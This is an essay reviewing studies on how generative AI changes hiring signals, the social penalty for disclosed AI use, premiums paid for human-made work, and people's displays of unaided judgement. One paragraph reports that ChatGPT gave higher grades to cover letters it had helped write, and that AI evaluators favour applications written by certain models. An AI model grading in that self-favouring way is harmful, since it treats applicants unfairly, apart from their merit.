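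They first had 137 students at two Dutch universities write a cover letter in about an hour, with only some allowed to use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing that some students had access to it. ChatGPT raised the overall grade by about 0.2 standard deviations, which was only borderline statistically significant, and the weakest letters improved most. The gains were in the openings and closings. The section on motivation, which mattered most to recruiters deciding whom to interview, did not improve significantly, although most students asked ChatGPT for help with it. Students with ChatGPT were no more likely to be invited to an interview.

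In the second experiment, 401 recruiters hired online each graded five of those letters. Some recruiters knew nothing about AI use, others knew that some letters had involved ChatGPT, and the rest knew which ones. The second group tried to pick out the ChatGPT letters and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew exactly which letters involved ChatGPT rated strong human-written letters about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than recruiters who knew only that some did, and were much more likely to want to interview the writers. They did not rate the other letters lower. This is some evidence of a premium on human writing in hiring, since the same letter did better when recruiters knew a person had written it.

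The premium may be smaller than it looks. Fully informed recruiters did not rate strong human letters significantly higher than recruiters who had heard nothing about AI did. Most of the gap arose because recruiters who suspected AI but couldn't spot it rated those letters lower. Knowing that a person wrote a good letter may therefore have restored its old value more than it added new value. The experiment also used only two strong human letters, and even recruiters who had heard nothing about AI preferred them to the strong ChatGPT letters, so the result may depend on those two letters.

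Employers could ask applicants to disclose AI use, but applicants can lie, and disclosure may have side effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research by Jussupow and colleagues, who found that people doing creative work with AI put less of themselves into it and let the AI do more when they expected an audience to learn of their AI use, because they feared they would get less credit for their creativity anyway.

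Employers may also use AI to read cover letters, in which case an applicant's success could depend partly on which AI model wrote theirs. Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the students' letters, and it gave higher marks to those it had helped write, without being told which those were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar bias, which does not depend on the candidate's quality.

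### Price and reputation on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a larger site of the same kind, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They could not see the cover letters, so they looked at how well four parts of a freelancer's profile (self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate) predicted how many contracts that person won. They then compared fields with high AI exposure, such as translation, with fields that AI barely affects, such as audio production.

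After ChatGPT's release, self-description, credentials and reputation together contributed 7.8% less to demand in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. Part of the fall occurred because freelancers in the most exposed fields won 7% fewer contracts relative to the others, and the four contributions have to add up to the predicted demand. The rise in the contribution of price is more informative, because it happened even as their relative number of contracts fell.

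Freelancers with strong profiles had always won more contracts than those with weak ones, but Siddiq and Zhang also found that this advantage shrank by an extra 6% in the most exposed fields after ChatGPT. In those fields, work moved from expensive freelancers towards cheaper ones. This shift reached about 8% in the final year, but over the whole period it was too small to rule out chance.

Degrees and good reviews lost weight along with freelancers' descriptions of themselves, even though AI cannot give someone a degree or a genuine history of good reviews, so faked letters cannot be the whole explanation. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, which they call commoditisation, so that it matters less whom they hire. This would also explain the shift towards cheaper freelancers, since a client who expects similar work from everyone has little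 reason to pay more. But Siddiq and Zhang cannot fully separate a change in clients' judgement from a change in the jobs that clients post, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* points out.

Reputation came to matter more on Freelancer.com and less on Upwork. The Freelancer.com studies look at the same kinds of job before and after AI, while the Upwork study compares fields exposed to AI with unexposed ones. Timing may also matter. The Freelancer.com data end in 2023 and mid-2024, when AI could write a coder's application far better than it could do the coder's job, while the Upwork effects are largest in the most recent year. Employers who can no longer trust cover letters will look for other evidence of ability if they need an able person, but they have less need for it if they think anyone with AI can do the job.

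### What replaces the letter

Better methods of reading applications are unlikely to bring the signal back. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves that, in its model, no rule for scoring applicants' own reports can keep its benefit as applicants' skill at manipulating those reports becomes more unequal. In practice, employers need evidence beyond applicants' own reports, such as a record of past work, a trial job or a supervised test.

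A record of past work is the easiest evidence for an employer to use, and it favours people who have already been hired. On Freelancer.com, applicants who had never won a job there sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. A thoughtful cover letter had been one of the few ways they could stand out.

A trial job gives applicants a chance to show what they can do. The economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for short data-entry jobs on a site similar to Freelancer.com and published reviews of their work. These workers later found more work than the applicants she had not hired. Galdin and Silbert suggest short exploratory contracts as one way to make up for the loss of the cover letter as a signal. But a trial now shows what a person can produce with AI, which is usually what the employer wants to know, so deliberate thinking will count only if it improves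 the result.

Live interviews and supervised tests can show what a person can do alone, but they take time. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's data seriously considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT's release. A 15-minute call with each of those applicants would take more than four hours, for a job that pays about $108. Most of these employers will sensibly look at the reviews instead. Four hours of calls is easier to justify for a permanent post that pays $80,000 a year, so interviews and tests should spread mainly in ordinary employment and in education.

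Some organisations have already moved this way. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews to check that candidates had the fundamentals. The accountancy body ACCA announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026, because cheating tools were outpacing its safeguards. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites press reports of colleges turning to oral exams and of a publication that takes pitches only by phone. These examples show that institutions distrust unsupervised writing, but not how widespread the change is.

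The evidence on whether interviews and tests reward thinking is older and better. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance, measured as a correlation between 0 (no link) and 1.

| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.33 |
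| Test of general reasoning ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Structured interviews predict job performance much better than ordinary conversations do, so whether live interviews reward thinking or charm depends on how employers run them. Even a good structured interview rewards social skill and job knowledge as well as reasoning.

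Almost all of that research dates from before chatbots, when employees reasoned unaided at work as well as in the test. If they now work with AI all day, a test taken without it may predict their performance less well, and employers would have less reason to use one. The tests would still be useful for jobs where people must judge quickly without help or catch AI's mistakes.

Employers' choices could also affect how many people learn to think well. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes a model by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which workers can easily use AI to produce work and sell it. Effort then stops signaling ability, and workers of every type invest too little in their skills. On Freelancer.com, newcomers who read the brief carefully and write a good letter now get much less credit for it than in 2022, so they have less reason to do so.

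## How people judge those who think with and without AI

Employers on Freelancer.com stopped rewarding careful letters once they could no longer tell who had taken care. When people know how someone worked, most think less of a person who used AI. This is the most direct evidence on whether people admire unaided thinking, but it doesn't show that they do. Suppose readers give the author of a report 5 out of 7, or 4 if they learn that AI helped. An author who worked alone now outscores one who used AI, but scores no higher than authors did before chatbots. For unaided thinking to become a status signal, the score for working alone would have to rise above 5, and most experiments measure only the gap between the two scores.

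### Lazier and less competent

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool.

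In the second experiment described in Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than employees in the other two groups. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description, and the result stayed the same.

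Raters marked employees down more for using AI than for getting a colleague's help. An employee who asks a colleague hasn't thought alone either, so a preference for unaided thinking doesn't explain the difference, and something about AI in particular bothered the raters. They also knew nothing else about the employee, and Reif suspects that the penalty would be weaker for someone with an established reputation.

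Raters might also have assumed that work done with AI would be worse. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average than the others did. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) puts this gap at 0.31 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical rating of the supposed AI user was lower than about 62% of the ratings given when the author had supposedly worked alone.

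Unlike Reif and colleagues, Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers. The software-engineering publication LeadDev reports a penalty of 6% for men and 13% for women, and says male engineers who did not use AI rated women who did as 26% less competent. Some reviewers seem to have taken the AI label as confirming a doubt they already had about the author.

### What people hold against AI users

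One complaint is that AI users get rewards they have not earned. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people in Britain to count emojis in crowded pictures. Participants could get the correct answer from AI by pressing a button, and perfect scorers earned a £1 bonus. Then 491 other people learned how many of the five pictures each scorer had used AI for. They could spend some of their own 40p to cut that person's bonus by 5p for every 1p spent, and gained nothing by doing so.

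On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI for every picture, at a cost of about 7p to themselves. They destroyed more when someone had used AI for more pictures. Some people destroy others' money in such games without any grievance, so AI use does not account for the whole 36%. Counting emojis also takes patience more than reasoning. Participants were punishing people for an easy reward, and the experiment did not test whether they admired good thinking.

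A second complaint is about honesty. Dolan's *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which workers wrote a social media post and reported how long it had taken. In the first, 392 managers did not see the post, only whether detection software had classed it as the worker's own, AI-generated or copied from someone else. They then either accepted the reported time or paid to check it. Checking left the manager with $1.00. Accepting the report paid $1.50 if the worker had been honest and nothing if the worker had exaggerated. A manager trying to earn the most would therefore accept only if the worker was at least two-thirds likely to be honest.

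Managers had a 68% chance of accepting a worker's time sheet if the worker had written the post alone, 24% if they had used AI and 11% if they had copied it. The game gives managers a particular reason to distrust AI users, because someone whose post took one minute has more room to exaggerate than someone whose post took thirty. A manager could therefore doubt the time sheet without thinking less of the worker's mind. Consistent with this, the gap persisted after Meyers and colleagues allowed for how competent the managers thought the worker was.

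People may also doubt that AI users understand what they hand in. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that engineers who use AI are more likely to miss basic problems in their code. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives his claim some support, since programmers found fewer planted errors in code they had produced with a chatbot. Colleagues then have to deal with the result. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received "workslop", AI output that looks finished but has little substance. Those workers estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. If this is the main objection to AI users, a person who checked everything the AI produced could escape the penalty without doing the thinking alone.

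The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six preregistered studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, with 3,935 British participants. The studies compared tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to apologies, love letters and wedding vows. Participants judged people who outsourced the personal tasks to AI as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when those people had finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and admitted to it. They were far less critical of people who outsourced code or a schedule.

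This counts against the status prediction. A wedding vow written by AI offends people because the person who used it seems not to care about the marriage. Hardly anyone expects a colleague to care that much about a market analysis, which is closer to code than to a vow. If the Kent pattern holds, people mind AI use least in the kind of work where unaided analytic thinking would have to be noticed to signal status.

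### Whether the penalty shrinks as AI use spreads

Reif and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared under two conditions, one of which was that the rater also used AI. In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed a task. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick non-users, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick daily users.

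The other condition was that the task suited AI. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either handwriting notes or sending personalised emails. For the handwritten notes, raters who did not use AI thought that candidates who did were lazy and a poor fit. For the emails, raters thought AI users were slightly better suited than other candidates. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, gives writing and coding as examples of tasks where AI users risk less.

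The code-review experiment fits the first condition very well. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. If adoption rose from 41% to 98% and both penalties stayed the same, the average penalty would fall from about 0.3 to 0.03. But early adopters may have thought well of AI users before they started, and people who adopt AI later because their employer tells them to may not change their minds.

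Butler and colleagues tested this at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participating engineers used AI to write code. In late 2025, 447 of them each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's AI use and seniority. The estimated penalty for using AI was 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether every reviewer noticed the labels, and missed labels would hide some of any penalty. But their estimate rules out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found.

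The seniority label did matter. The same reviewers thought identical code was less readable and less secure, and its author less skilful, when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work. Reviewers who cannot easily judge the quality of the thinking seem to fall back on rank, so people who hope to earn admiration by reasoning well may see the credit go to those who already have a title.

Other studies find a penalty even where AI is common.

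| Study | Raters | Share who use AI | Effect of learning that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | 41% | Author's competence rated 9% lower |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | 98% | None detected |
| Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* | 961 US office workers | 94%, from a separate survey | Colleague 24 points less likely to get a recommendation |

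In a spring 2026 experiment, the software company Atlassian showed every participant the same email summarising a business proposal, and showed some a note saying that AI had helped with it. When workers explained that AI had helped them support the team, 51% of raters recommended them, against 43% when they said it had saved them time. Both groups did worse than workers who said nothing about AI. Meyers and colleagues found that managers who used AI themselves still distrusted workers who used it. Butler and colleagues describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which raters who were keen on technology penalised AI users less, but still penalised them.

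The employer's attitude may explain the difference better than the rater's habits. In Meyers and colleagues' studies, trust fell significantly unless an explicit company policy encouraged AI. In Atlassian's experiment, participants who said their own teams celebrated AI use hardly saw the AI user as lazy, and rated the person more efficient than someone who had not mentioned AI. This comparison is less reliable than a randomised one because participants described their own teams. Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to encourage AI, so its engineers are a poor guide to workplaces in general.

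Younger people are no more accepting of AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants. Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* describes a survey led by the Wharton business school in which nearly 80% of Generation Z respondents said AI makes people lazier, though they were using it more themselves.

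None of these teams asked similar people the same questions several years apart, so any trend has to be inferred by comparing different groups. The comparison suggests that the penalty for using AI can disappear among colleagues whose employer approves of it, but lasts longer among patients, clients and strangers. A consultant who refuses to use AI might therefore impress clients but puzzle colleagues.

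### Recruiters who prefer AI skills

A rival prediction is that status will go to people who use AI well. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, most of them in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate they would interview. Over 22,195 choices, listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Two equal candidates would each have a 50% chance.

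AI skills helped software engineers most, raising their chance of an interview to about 72% with an online certificate, and graphic designers least. In written comments, 44% of recruiters assessing designers were negative about AI skills, compared with 22% of those assessing engineers. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly rewarded these skills much more than other recruiters did, a pattern also seen among Reif and colleagues' hiring managers. AI skills also helped candidates aged about 60 compete with rivals aged about 32. An older software engineer had a 38% chance of an interview without AI skills and roughly 44% to 50% with a company or university certificate.

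These recruiters' judgments are consistent with those of the raters who thought AI users lazy. A recruiter could want to hire people who list AI skills on their CVs, because those skills show what they can do, and still think less of a particular report when a note says AI drafted it, because the author did not do that work.

The experiment only partly supports the rival prediction, because employers interview people they expect to be useful, which is closer to paying them than to admiring them. Also, no candidate claimed to reason unusually well without AI, so the recruiters never had to choose between the two abilities. The signal may not last, because anybody can claim AI skills, and in most comparisons the claim worked almost as well as a certificate. If every applicant makes the claim, it will be no more use for telling applicants apart than AI-written cover letters are. The Microsoft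 AI Economy Institute paid for the study, but the CVs differed only in what the researchers chose to vary, which leaves little room for a sponsor's influence.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) theorize that machines will take over any work whose results people can measure, and that pay for it will fall towards the cost of computing, however prestigious the work used to be. The gains would go to people who can verify what machines produce and accept liability for it, and to work valued for status and human connection. Analysts whose cases a machine can judge would have to check its work or find clients who prefer human judgement.

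### Paying more for human work

The term "human-provenance premium" comes from McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. They argue that cheap AI output will lower the pay of ordinary knowledge workers, while a smaller group will earn more because buyers can be sure that a human did the work.

| Kind of work | Examples | What the buyer pays for |
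|---|---|---|
| Relational presence | Therapy, care, tutoring | Attention that another person chooses to give |
| Aesthetic provenance | Handmade ceramics, bespoke tailoring | An object that carries the trace of someone's effort |
| Accountability | Law, medicine, licensed engineering | Someone who answers for mistakes |

Many jobs mix the three. A therapist, for example, gives attention and carries legal responsibility. For work that combines people and AI, McGurk and Khachaturov ask whether the customer is buying the human part. A patient who pays a therapist to listen is buying the listening, even if software writes the notes. A company that orders a sales forecast usually isn't buying anyone's presence.

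Few of these premiums reward unaided reasoning. A lawyer who signs a contract drafted by AI is as liable as one who wrote every clause. Clients pay the lawyer to take on that liability, and also for judgement if it makes the contract safer. Tutors and therapists do reason, but their clients value being known by someone. The premium for human-made work comes closest, since a reader might want an essay because a person worked it out. The experiments mostly used objects and pictures, so it is hard to tell from them whether such readers would pay for the reasoning or only for the human origin.

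In 2015 Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that people considered the same product more attractive when it was labelled handmade. They argued that buyers felt a handmade thing contained love. People were keener to buy handmade gifts for those close to them, but not for distant acquaintances. They also paid more when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best product, so they were not paying for skill or thought.

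Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings labelled at random as human-made or AI-made. Viewers rated the paintings labelled human-made higher for beauty, profundity and worth. *Me vs. the machine?* found a similar preference in written advice. Participants read the same advice from ChatGPT, and those who thought another online worker had written it found it more effective and more authentic than those who knew its source. This is closer to the prediction than any result about pottery, because it concerns credit for thinking. But the participants were rating the advice, and they may have thought no better of the worker.

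Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas (2026) used auctions in which people had a financial reason to bid what an artwork was worth to them. According to McGurk and Khachaturov, bidders valued art less when they believed AI had been involved, and even a little AI involvement caused a disproportionately large drop. Mandel and Imas compare this to contamination. If buyers of essays reacted the same way, a writer who used AI to tidy one paragraph would lose much of what a writer who used it for everything would lose, despite having done nearly all the thinking. The premium for human work would then depend largely on whether AI was used at all, and would be a poor measure of how much anyone had reasoned. By contrast, Niszczota and Grützner's participants punished people in proportion to their use of AI.

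McGurk and Khachaturov also predict that human-made work could become a Veblen good, though they admit that nobody has systematically documented this. If buyers pay $200 for a portrait by a person and $120 for an equally good one by a machine, the premium is $80. The human portrait would be a Veblen good only if raising its price to $400 attracted more buyers. Existing experiments show only the premium, which McGurk and Khachaturov call a precondition for a Veblen effect.

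Factories ruined most artisans, including hand-loom weavers, rather than turning them into luxury suppliers. McGurk and Khachaturov think AI differs because it also competes in markets where people care who made a thing, but they accept that these markets may support few livelihoods. They think the most likely buyers are institutions that need a responsible person and people who have grown rich from owning AI infrastructure. Platforms that certify work as human could keep much of the premium buyers pay for it.

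### Displaying one's own judgement

If unaided thinking brings status, some people should make a point of showing it, even when doing so hurts them. The best evidence that they do comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), a field experiment with 450 freelancers on Upwork. The freelancers sorted images into categories, saw an AI recommendation after each answer and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a second job at double the pay. Some freelancers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

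Freelancers switched in 30.5% of cases when only their accuracy was visible and in 26.2% when their switching was visible too. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they gave up correct answers to look more independent. Almog told some of them that the evaluator already knew about their strong record, but this made no difference. Afterwards they could choose one trait for Almog to praise in public feedback on their profiles. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal their use of AI.

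The freelancers were right about how others would judge them. Almog later asked some of the returning freelancers to rate one another, with pay that depended on how accurate their partner would be. They marked someone down slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for giving one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, people relied less on AI when others could see it, which lowered their own chance of a bonus. Their motive was status in the strict sense, because only their image depended on what others saw.

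Refusing an AI's advice could work as a costly signal. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time. Someone who is equally accurate alone loses no accuracy by ignoring it, while someone who is right 60% of the time loses a lot. But these evaluators could already see everyone's accuracy, and on average the freelancers who ignored more advice did worse. They also spent only about 20 seconds on each image. Ignoring the advice showed their confidence, which a person can have without thinking much.

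Such a display is also easy to fake outside an experiment that records every click, and people know it. In one group of Niszczota and Grützner's study, members reported their own AI use. Participants destroyed more of the money of people who said they had used no AI than of people whose records showed they had used none. Doctors who advertise that they never use AI, or mathematicians who wear the badge of the AI-free caucus, may meet the same suspicion once the public assumes that everyone uses it.

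The evidence about reading is older and more limited. In a 2009 online survey for World Book Day in Britain, about two-thirds of respondents admitted pretending to have read a book, most often *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. So reading carried enough prestige for people to lie about it long before chatbots. In 2023 psychologists at Durham University showed 167 adults stills from video calls. Viewers found people more trustworthy and competent in front of a bookcase, but houseplants had much the same effect.

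No published study seems to have measured whether people now read or reason without AI to impress others, or whether others are impressed. The claims in Snail Mail and similar essays rest on the writers' own observations. A proper test would describe the same piece of reasoning to one group as done without AI, to a second as done with AI, and to a third with no mention of AI. If people admire thinking done without AI, the first group would rate the reasoning higher than the third. The experiment with recruiters and students' cover letters came closest to such a test, and it found no significant difference of that kind.
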